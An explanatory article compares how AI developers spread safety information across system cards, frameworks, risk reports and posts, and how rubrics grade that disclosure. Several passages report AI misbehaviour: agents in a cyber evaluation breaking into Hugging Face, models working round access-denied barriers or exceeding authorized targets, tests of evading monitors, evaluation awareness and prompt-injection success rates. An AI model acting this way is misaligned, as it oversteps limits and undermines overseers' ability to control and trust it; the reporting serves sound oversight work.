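# Grading AI safety disclosure spread across system cards, risk reports and blog posts

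## Where do frontier AI developers publish safety information?

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, that build general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. All of them publish something about the risks of their models, at first because they had promised to and lately because some laws require it. Safety disclosure is what a developer publishes about its models' risks, tests and safeguards, or about how it manages risk. This information is rarely all in one place. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon may find the test results in a document released with the model, the definition of an unacceptable result in a company policy older than the model, and a description of the safeguards in a research paper.

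University groups and non-profit organisations grade developers on how complete the safety information they publish is. They use a rubric, a set of written rules for scoring disclosures. Each question in the rubric is called an indicator, for example whether the developer reported tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### The kinds of document

Frontier AI developers publish most of their safety information in seven kinds of document. The table gives the usual case for each, but nearly every cell has exceptions.

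| Document | Main readers | Usual contents | Model or company | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card or model card | Users, software developers, researchers, regulators | Capabilities, limits, safety tests, safeguards | One model, or a few close relatives | Appears around the model's release; addenda may follow |
| Safety framework | Regulators, researchers, the company's own staff | Danger thresholds, plans for testing and protection | Company | From every few weeks to about once a year |
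| Framework update | Readers of the framework | What changed and why, sometimes a review of past compliance | Company | With each new version |
| Risk report | Outside reviewers, board, staff, public | Threats, evidence, safeguards, an overall judgement of risk | All covered models together | Every three to six months at Anthropic |
| Research paper | Other researchers | A method or finding in detail | Often neither: a technique, or several models | Seldom |
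| Blog post | General public, press | An announcement, a summary, a change of practice | Either | Seldom; a new post follows |
| Incident report | People affected, security specialists, public | What went wrong, why, and the remedy | The models and systems involved | After the event, as an investigation proceeds |

"System card" and "model card" are now two names for much the same thing. Google writes model cards, while OpenAI mostly writes system cards, though its hub for these documents, the *Deployment safety* page, lists some of each. Cards differ in how much information they are meant to include. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes a model card as a source of essential information and refers readers who want more to a technical report, which is closer to an academic paper. According to Google DeepMind's frontier safety page, the card summarizes the results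 of its evaluations, and separate safety reports give them in full.

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for assessing and limiting severe risks, and it is not tied to one model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found twelve companies with one. The typical framework names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could enable severe harm. It also says when the company will test for those abilities, how it will protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, what limits it will put on use, and when it will stop development or deployment. METR sorted this content into nine elements and found only three of them in all twelve frameworks: safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability, and a procedure for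 updates. A framework describes what a company plans to do, while the results appear in other documents.

Many framework updates are routine, but some contain information about how well a company tested particular models. In its October 2024 update, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. A grader who reads only system cards could easily miss this.

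A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer assesses the risk from its models and safeguards taken together. The clearest definition is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Each report covers every model on public release at a chosen date, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It must describe the threats Anthropic considered, the evidence on each model and the safeguards in place, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic acknowledges that these reports share significant content with system cards, but they add the overall judgement. They also follow a separate schedule, so a new model does not by itself trigger a new report, although a significantly more capable one does require some published analysis of its risks.

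Developers publish papers, posts and incident reports on no fixed schedule. ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to companies' web pages, shows OpenAI's safety page listing a March 2026 research post on how models control their written reasoning and an August 2026 post on the pace of development, alongside system cards. Other sources fit none of the seven kinds. OpenAI's October 2025 list of its transparency channels includes reports on enforcement against misuse, threat intelligence reports and a "safety evaluation hub", which is a web page of test results. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* explains that system cards give figures from launch, and OpenAI wanted somewhere to update them. Some disclosure appears on other organisations' sites. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a questionnaire from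 an intergovernmental body, OpenAI answers partly by linking to its system cards.

### How the set grew

The model card came first. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish a one- or two-page record of it. The paper suggested nine sections, including basic details, intended use, test data, results and ethical considerations. It recommended breaking down results by sex, age, skin type and combinations of these, because researchers had found that commercial face recognition made more errors on darker-skinned women. Its two worked examples, a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector, were small models by present standards.

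Mitchell and colleagues hoped that engineers, policymakers, organisations choosing a model, and people affected by a model's output would all read model cards. They also wrote that their list of sections was not meant to be exhaustive and did not require companies to reveal proprietary training methods. Graders today are therefore measuring the completeness of a kind of document that was introduced without a standard for completeness.

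Meta published the first document under the name "system card" in February 2022. It described how Instagram ranks posts in a user's feed, which involves several models and other software. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that the same image classifier may be used in a filter for harmful content or in a recommender, so a card for the classifier alone leaves out much of what happens to the user. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022), in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, proposed that a system card should show the system's components, how they interact and how they use people's data.

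In 2023, OpenAI adopted the name for a more ambitious document, the *GPT-4 System Card*. It drew on both earlier ideas and covered usage policies, access controls and monitoring as well as the model itself. It still discussed bias, but it also covered weapons, cybersecurity and a preliminary test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts for the work. OpenAI said the card was not comprehensive, and it left image capabilities and custom fine-tuning (further training by customers) out of scope.

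Governments then got companies to commit to these practices. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promised to publish a report for each significant new public release of a model more powerful overall than their existing best. The report was to include safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

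At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to publish a company-wide safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. They also committed to being transparent with the public about how they carry it out, according to an archived copy of the text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. The first edition of METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), counted three by the time of the summit, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

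Risk reports are the newest type of publication. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic published a Sabotage Risk Report on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, about the risk that a model might pursue goals its developers did not intend. Two weeks later a complete rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, took effect. It committed Anthropic to regular reports on the risk across all its deployed models.

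### Why the information scatters

None of these documents replaced an earlier one, so the set has only grown. This matters more if different teams write them, and *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) argues that the work is split between engineers who care most about performance, safety teams who assess risk, and communications staff who manage what the public hears. Without a shared process, information stays in separate wikis, reports and announcements. The paper adds that documentation is expensive and that detail about training can help competitors. It offers this explanation without measuring it, but the explanation seems plausible given how differently the documents read.

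Safety information is also scattered because frameworks and models change at different times. A framework outlasts individual models, so it makes sense to explain a threshold there once and refer to it in each system card. But when a company rewrites its framework, earlier findings still depend on the old version. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 accompanied a finding that the model did not cross a threshold called AI R&D-4, and within two weeks Anthropic had replaced the version of the framework that defined it. To understand the finding, a reader needs that old version as well as the report. Anthropic issued five versions, 3.0 to 3.4, between February and July 2026.

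Developers often publish information about a model after releasing it. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A week earlier, a Google spokesperson had told the magazine that testing was done and documentation was "forthcoming". Developers also publish further documents when they change a model. OpenAI's hub lists addenda and updates to several system cards, and one addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card is about a model with a different name, GPT-6.1 Terra.

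The deepest cause, in our sources' accounts and on the evidence of the documents, is that no common standard says what goes where.

The White House text listed what a report should contain but left its form open, and the Seoul text asked for transparency about implementation without naming a document for it. Under Anthropic's policy, it doesn't matter which public document contains an earlier analysis. When the company decides whether a model needs a fresh one, it counts risks already analysed in "a prior Risk Report, System Card, or other public artifact". System cards are also one of several competing formats. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, from the main public repository of AI models, lists them alongside FactSheets and Reward Reports. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards from that repository and the documentation of five frontier models, and found 947 different section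 names, 97 of them for usage information alone.

New laws require some safety information to appear in particular documents, but one early effect has been to increase the number of documents. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of Google's framework, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a compliance framework separate from their safety framework, while Google has not.

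### Two decisions for every grader

A grader has to decide which documents to admit as evidence, because information found only in other documents earns no credit. For example, an indicator might give credit for explaining how the developer chose which biological threats to test for. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind explains in a separate framework report that it drew on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and internal judgement. The grader can give credit if the rubric admits that report, but if it admits only the model card, credit depends on how much of the explanation Google included in the card's summary.

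A rubric also needs a cut-off date, after which new publications no longer count. A grader using a cut-off of 9 April 2025 would have found no card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by August 2025 Google was referring readers to a technical report on the Gemini 2.5 series.

The grader must also choose whether the graded unit is a model, a product or a company. Anthropic, for example, expects to analyse similar models together in its risk reports. Such an analysis counts if the company is graded, but if each model is graded separately, the grader must decide whether one passage about a group is enough for every model in it. Crediting a model with information about another model, or about the company as a whole, is called carry-over. A rubric can allow it freely, restrict it or forbid it.

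### What completeness means

Completeness is the share of a rubric's indicators for which the admitted documents contain adequate information. If a grader finds adequate information for 14 of 20 indicators, completeness is 70%. The figure depends on the choice of indicators and documents, and on what counts as adequate. Mamirov and colleagues, for instance, distinguish among information that is detailed, merely mentioned, or absent. A grader who accepts a mention will report a higher figure than one who requires detail, even when both grade the same documents.

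A complete safety disclosure can still be wrong. Under Anthropic's rules for outside review of its risk reports, reviewers assess whether a report contains enough information to judge the risks. They separately assess how strong its reasoning is and whether they disagree with its claims. Most completeness grades cover only whether there is enough information, so a developer can satisfy a completeness indicator by fully describing a badly designed test.

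A completeness score does not measure how safe a model is. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI reported that the model, without safeguards, gave more detailed guidance on illegal activities, and that the safeguards it had added were limited and in some cases brittle. Disclosing such weaknesses raises a completeness score. A low score is also ambiguous. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and the absence of a card neither confirmed nor refuted this. Under the Seoul commitments, companies may also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or disproportionately expose commercial secrets, but should share those details with governments. A grader working from public documents therefore usually cannot tell whether a company kept a test private or never ran it.

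## Which documents accompany a single model release?

A developer that releases a frontier model publishes several documents within a few days, and these refer to older documents that are still in force. Two releases from September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, are documented well enough to trace this pattern.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The main safety document is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and the launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), summarizes some of the card's findings for customers. METR (2026) published a summary of its own tests the same day. In the card, Anthropic refers readers to a company-wide risk report from August for its overall judgement of the risk from misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August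 report is 186 pages long and almost all new material.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI described the model's cyber capabilities in a post called *Path to Astra* and promised more detail in the system card. Two days later it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a launch post and a short summary called *Safety overview* (2026). All of these followed a serious incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report about the incident in August.

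| Release | Date in 2026 | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 8 July | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Company rules in force at release |
| Opus 5.5 | August | Risk report, 186 pages | Risk across Anthropic's models |
| Opus 5.5 | 17 September | Post on the pace of AI development | Share of research that Claude leads |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | System card | Tests and safeguards for this model |
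| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Launch post | Performance, price, short safety summary |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | METR's summary | Outside tests of the effect on AI research |
| Astra | In force at release | Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's safety framework, with its capability levels |
| Astra | 26 August | Hugging Face incident technical report | The July attack |
| Astra | 1 September | *Path to Astra* | Cyber capability, access, remaining risks |
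| Astra | 3 September | System card, about 40,000 words with later appendices | Tests and safeguards for this model |
| Astra | 3 September | Safety overview, about 800 words | Seven main safety points |
| Astra | 3 September | Launch post | Performance, with some alignment results |
| Astra | 9, 22 and 29 September | Revisions to the system card | Corrections, two appendices on other models and products |

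The list could also include Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 under the framework as well as under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The roadmap lists goals for Anthropic's safety work, and Anthropic updated it in April after meeting two of them.

### Ten questions put to both releases

The next table shows where a reader can find information on ten questions that a grader might ask about any release.

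| Question | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What did tests on biological risk find? | System card | System card, including attempts to get round refusals; no finding in the safety overview |
| What did cyber tests find? | System card | System card; in brief, safety overview |
| How hard did testers try to draw out abilities? | System card; METR's summary | System card |
| Who tested the model from outside? | Launch post; system card; METR's summary | System card |
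| How did the company use the model before release? | Risk reports, for internal models that pose significantly greater risks | System card; in brief, safety overview |
| How does the company protect the weights? | February risk report | System card; in brief, safety overview |
| How does AI affect the company's own research? | System card; METR's summary; post of 17 September | Not among the safety overview's seven points |
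| Does the model stay within its limits? | System card; launch post; August risk report for the overall rating | System card; safety overview; launch post |
| What safeguards apply to users? | System card; launch post | System card; safety overview; *Path to Astra* |
| What has gone wrong? | August risk report | Incident technical report; system card |

OpenAI puts a great deal into one long system card, while Anthropic divides its disclosures between a system card for one model and risk reports that cover all its models. The difference is clearest for security. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a section on model weight security. For Astra, OpenAI describes encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and tighter access controls in the system card itself.

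The Astra card also has a section on internal use, which the safety overview covers in one sentence. OpenAI's framework required safeguards even inside the company because of the model's cyber ability. Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it widely available as a coding agent. A monitoring system alerts people who can stop a task, and OpenAI paused any work that did not yet comply.

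Even a direct answer in one card can depend on an earlier card. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1, but not with novel ones, which would be CB-2. One reason is that the model did not improve on several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.1. To check that reasoning, a reader would need Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier.

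The Opus 5.5 system card reports that the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test included and shows no sign of being able to develop novel offensive capabilities. However, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. The card's cyber results therefore describe a different model from the one customers usually get for security work.

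Readers have to piece together how hard testers tried, which matters because weak attempts make a model look less capable than it is. To test whether Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training, which would be less likely to refuse. OpenAI ran many of its alignment tests at Astra's maximum reasoning effort and without the safeguards that users encounter, and in some tests it instructed the model to evade its monitors. These details are attached to individual tests, so a grader looking for one overall statement of effort may not find it even when the evidence is there.

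The two releases also differ in who tested them. Anthropic names METR and Frontier Design as outside testers. The Astra card includes tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions in a web page or file, meant to redirect the model) by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses. Gray Swan estimated that attackers given 15 attempts per scenario would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations of Opus 5.5 and, from June, GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of Astra.

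A reader's impression of whether Astra stays within its limits will depend on which document they open. In the launch post, OpenAI describes a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases. In the safety overview, OpenAI says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting boundaries. The card covers the same test and several others, with more mixed results. In one, OpenAI gave the model simulated office work, let it run into a barrier such as an access-denied error, and recorded whether it looked for a way around it. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also explains in the card that the 0% result comes from two planted targets in unusually hard hacking problems, so it is limited evidence about other tasks. The launch post's sentence about the test mentions neither the 19% result nor this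 limitation.

Anthropic's most uncomfortable disclosures are in the August risk report. The report describes a gap in safeguards on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also concluded that "other, similar issues unknown to us" were more likely to exist. The February report had not considered these platforms, and Anthropic revised that report's risk rating from "very low" to "low".

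The rating for misalignment moved in the same direction over the summer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, relied on a rating of "very low" for a related model, Fable 5. In the Opus 5.5 card, the risk "remains" low. Anthropic had already changed the rating by 1 September, and it gives its reasons in the August risk report. Someone who reads only the two system cards could mistakenly think the rating changed because the new model is more dangerous.

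### The pace of Anthropic's own research

A model that greatly speeds up AI research could leave less time for safety work on the models that follow. Anthropic published two findings on this within a week. On 17 September, it said in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure is for August and covers work that humans still supervised. On 22 September, it said in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and that the model was still far from substituting for its research scientists and engineers.

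These two findings can both be true, because the first is about a share of the work and the second is about speed. As a rough example, if Claude instantly finished tasks that used to fill 26% of researchers' time, and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% of the old time. That is a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to take over half the work.

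But Claude may also help people with the work they still lead. If they finish it *s* times as fast, the overall speed-up is *s*/0.74, which reaches 2 when *s* is about 1.5. So we can't tell from the 26% figure whether the pace has doubled. The calculation also ignores computing power, which can hold research back however quickly the other work gets done. The share is uncertain too, since Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

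Someone who reads only the card's summary learns that the pace has not doubled, but not that the share of work led by Claude rose from almost nothing to 26% in six months. That trend is probably more useful for judging what the next model might do. But someone who has seen only the 26% figure could easily infer a much larger acceleration than Anthropic's measures show.

METR's separately published summary adds a third view, but it is not fully independent of Anthropic. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which also appears in the system card. METR assessed whether Opus 5.5 would "dramatically" accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Its testers had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a version of a competition to train a small language model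 as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

In the card, Anthropic describes the outside findings as consistent with its own conclusion. That is a modest claim, because METR did not try to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Tests of a model's ability are also more direct evidence of what it could do for researchers than of what had already happened inside the company.

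Some of the evidence on that second point may not be public. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic gave METR a nonpublic supplement that included some results of internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. A reader who collected every public document at that time would still have had less evidence than METR.

### Repeated text, revisions and figures that differ

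METR's summary appears in two places, and so do the seven points of OpenAI's safety overview, which are repeated almost word for word in the first section of the Astra card. The card has one extra sentence, in the point about alignment, pointing to a later section on how the tests relate to training and what limits their results. The main limit it mentions is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested.

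That sentence may have been added later. According to the card's change log, OpenAI clarified these same matters in the alignment section on 9 September, but the log does not mention the opening summary. Either way, the overview lacks the sentence.

The overview has no change log, so smaller differences are hard to interpret. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in the week of the launch, describes OpenAI as reporting a "substantial" decrease in how well people can monitor the model through its written reasoning, but the overview's wording is only "decreased". eWeek may have paraphrased, or OpenAI may have reworded the page, and readers can't tell which from the page.

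Change logs help, but some record much more than others. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The log does not give the old scores, so readers cannot tell how large the error was. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the log for 10 February gives a test score both before correction (70.7%) and after (70.6%). It also records a change to the wording of a commitment, from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models". Anthropic explained that the new wording matched its original commitment. The added word "frontier" could affect which models the commitment covers.

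Revisions can remove information as well as add it. On 9 September OpenAI removed a chart comparing how often models reason about how they will be graded, saying it wanted to reduce confusion, and added examples of such reasoning. Later that month it updated some of its alignment tests and put Astra's new results in an appendix, with a note in the main text, so the card now has two sets of results for some tests. The same appendix covers GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another describes "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A grader who saved the card on 3 September would have a noticeably different document from one who opened it on 30 September.

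OpenAI's launch post and its card also give different figures for how often GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target on the test based on the Hugging Face incident. The rate is 48% in the post and 55.4% in the card. Both may be correct, because the card's figure is for maximum reasoning effort and the sentence in the post names no effort setting. OpenAI also warns in the card that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the figures it published at their launch. Someone who compares Sol's own card with the Astra card could therefore find differences that reflect neither an error nor a change in the test.

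Anthropic's launch post and system card differ more in emphasis. In the post, Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. In the card, it reports that the model did as well or better on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

### Google DeepMind's model cards and framework reports

Google DeepMind publishes a summary in the model card and the full results in a separate framework report. Both documents cover the same model and largely the same tests, so someone who reads only the card should learn the main findings but may miss the methods behind them, such as how Google chose the biological threats for Gemini 3 Pro.

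Anthropic's risk reports relate differently to the system card, because they cover subjects, such as the contractor platforms, that no test of a single model would reveal. Google's split between two documents may be easier to follow, provided that both appear on time, but the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late.

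## What happens when only one kind of document counts?

A grader can avoid most of the work of gathering documents by reading only one kind. Two published rubrics do this, one for safety frameworks and the other for the reports that developers publish with their models. Under both, a company gets almost no credit for information published elsewhere. The rule makes sense for frameworks, because they contain promises, but it is harder to defend for reports of test results.

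### Grading safety frameworks

In 2024, when few developers had a safety framework, researchers at GovAI proposed a rubric for judging these frameworks. It has seven criteria and 21 indicators that make them more concrete. A grader gives a framework one of six grades on each criterion, from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). The researchers suggested collecting grades through surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts answer questions, see the group's answers and can revise their own over several rounds. The researchers did not grade any companies themselves.

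In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve companies that had kept their promise at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework. They did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 narrow criteria because they thought a criterion as broad as "robustness" leaves open which practices would satisfy it. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they published a score, the relevant quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

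The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds risks, and risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it accepts and how it measures that. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. These dimensions and their criteria come from a method by Campos and colleagues that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria describe an ideal, so low scores are expected in a young industry.

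Each score is 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework does not mention the subject, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. A statement that the company "may consider" doing something scores lower than a firm commitment to do it.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
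| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

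The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 51%, well ahead of any real company. The gap between this row and the median is widest for governance, where AI companies could borrow risk committees and internal audits from banking. It is narrowest for analysis and evaluation, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods to copy.

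Small differences in these scores mean little. The study's main table gives OpenAI 35% for governance, but its appendix gives 39%. With the appendix figure, OpenAI's average across the four dimensions would be 34.25%, the same as Anthropic's. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi company in third place.

Stelling and colleagues write, "We assess only Frameworks, not other Provider documents", so system cards and research papers receive no credit. Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but the researchers graded only its Responsible Scaling Policy because that was more comprehensive.

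SaferAI's first edition, in 2024, counted all public documents. Stelling and colleagues changed the rule because a framework is a formal commitment to continuing practice, whereas a system card or paper may describe something a company did once. They also wanted a fairer comparison, since companies publish very different amounts, which could favor the larger ones. Finally, system cards vary in depth even within one company, which makes them hard to grade consistently. Because of the change, a company's score could fall between the two editions even if the company hadn't withdrawn anything.

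Their results also went out of date quickly. The highest overall score in the table went to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 with version 3.0, which no longer commits the company to pausing development unilaterally.

### Grading model reports

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for the other kind of document. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

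| Group | Criteria | An example of what the report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | A sample question and answer from the test |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions |
| Elicitation | 3 | How testers drew out the model's abilities |
| Performance | 3 | The uncertainty in the score and the number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | How well people do on the same test |
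| Interpretation | 5 | What results would have changed the conclusion |

A grader gives 1 point for each criterion that the report satisfies, 0.5 if it contains only the minimum information, and 0 otherwise. For a comparison with people, for example, the minimum is the number of people who took the test and their qualifications. For full credit, the developer must also explain how it recruited them. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies all the criteria.

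A model report is any document with several evaluations of a given model, including model cards, system cards and reports from government AI institutes. When a developer splits its results between two documents, as Google DeepMind does with a model card and a separate framework report, either could fit the definition. But a grader who picks one can't give credit for details that appear only in the other.

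Linked documents don't count either. If a benchmark's designers published human scores in their own paper, a developer who uses the benchmark gets no credit for those scores unless it repeats them. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place, so that important details don't get lost. They add that they limited the standard's scope partly because they didn't have the capacity to cover more in a first version.

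The rule is somewhat flexible. A developer that uses a public benchmark unchanged can meet the minimum requirement on how the answer key was written just by naming the benchmark and its designers' institution. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. The developer still gets credit if it says in the report that it did this and the body provides a statement about the information.

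In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to OpenAI's report for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. For most benchmarks, two analysts graded the report separately and then met to settle disagreements. They also sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment.

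Each benchmark has its own grade, so there is no overall score for a company. In the o3 report, OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a benchmark on laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for one on biological risk. Anthropic's highest count for any benchmark was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The denominators differ because some criteria are alternatives, such as one set for tests that people mark and another for tests that a model marks.

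Each report contained details that the others lacked. For a test of virology skills, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, while only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. Combining the best of the three reports would at least partly satisfy 16 of 23 criteria. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a clear statement of what results would have led to a different conclusion.

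The missing human scores are an example of what the one-document rule can hide. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see only that it had improved. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications to the chart, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. That is much more worrying than a modest improvement on the previous model, and someone who read only the model card would not have seen it.

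### A practice missing from the framework

In open-ended red teaming, testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. Campos and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as a foundation for this kind of testing. Yet when Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies on finding unknown risks, using criteria taken from that same method, eight scored 0% and none scored above 10%. To score well, a company had to commit in its framework to such testing before release and describe the testers' expertise, time and access to the model.

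Under SaferAI's 2024 rules, OpenAI's card could have earned some credit. The newer rule gives it none, but the low score is still useful. OpenAI promised a dedicated workstream for identifying new kinds of risk in an earlier version of its framework. It has since removed that promise, and someone who read only the system cards would miss the change. But the score could easily mislead someone who wants to know whether OpenAI has ever looked for unknown risks.

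A grader using STREAM would not score this red teaming separately, because STREAM's first version covers only benchmarks. But a developer must describe other important evidence to get full credit for its overall conclusion about chemical and biological risk, and red teaming on those risks would count.

Both rubrics cover elicitation. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for the elicitation strategies in its framework, the highest score of any company. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three model reports, including OpenAI's, met the criterion on elicitation. These findings are compatible because OpenAI explained its general approach well but did not report in enough detail what it did for particular tests.

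Companies' disclosure practices also differ from their promises. xAI scored 75% for committing to tell the public about its risks, while Google DeepMind scored 25%. But Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Google DeepMind publishes model cards and framework reports, though not always on time, and its framework doesn't promise either.

This helps explain why SaferAI's ranking differs from others. SaferAI puts Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), whereas AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies on safety, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The AI Safety Index, which uses some of SaferAI's indicators alongside other evidence, also puts Google DeepMind ahead. Meta's framework is more explicit about threats and monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".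 Google DeepMind's model cards and research can't make up for that when only the framework counts.

### Is one document enough?

A single document is much easier to grade thoroughly. The twelve frameworks came to more than 100 pages, which several people could read closely and discuss. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report alone is 186 pages. If graders had to search everything twelve companies publish, they would probably miss more from the companies that publish most, and their scores would partly depend on how long they searched.

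Counting only one kind of document also makes it easier to see when a company weakens a commitment. Google DeepMind defined one of its danger thresholds partly by whether a model could double the pace of AI progress seen from 2020 to 2024. The next version of its framework replaced this with a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments. Stelling and colleagues lowered both companies' scores on the affected criteria. A grader who accepted any public document might not have lowered them, since an old paper or system card could still earn the company credit for a practice it no longer promised.

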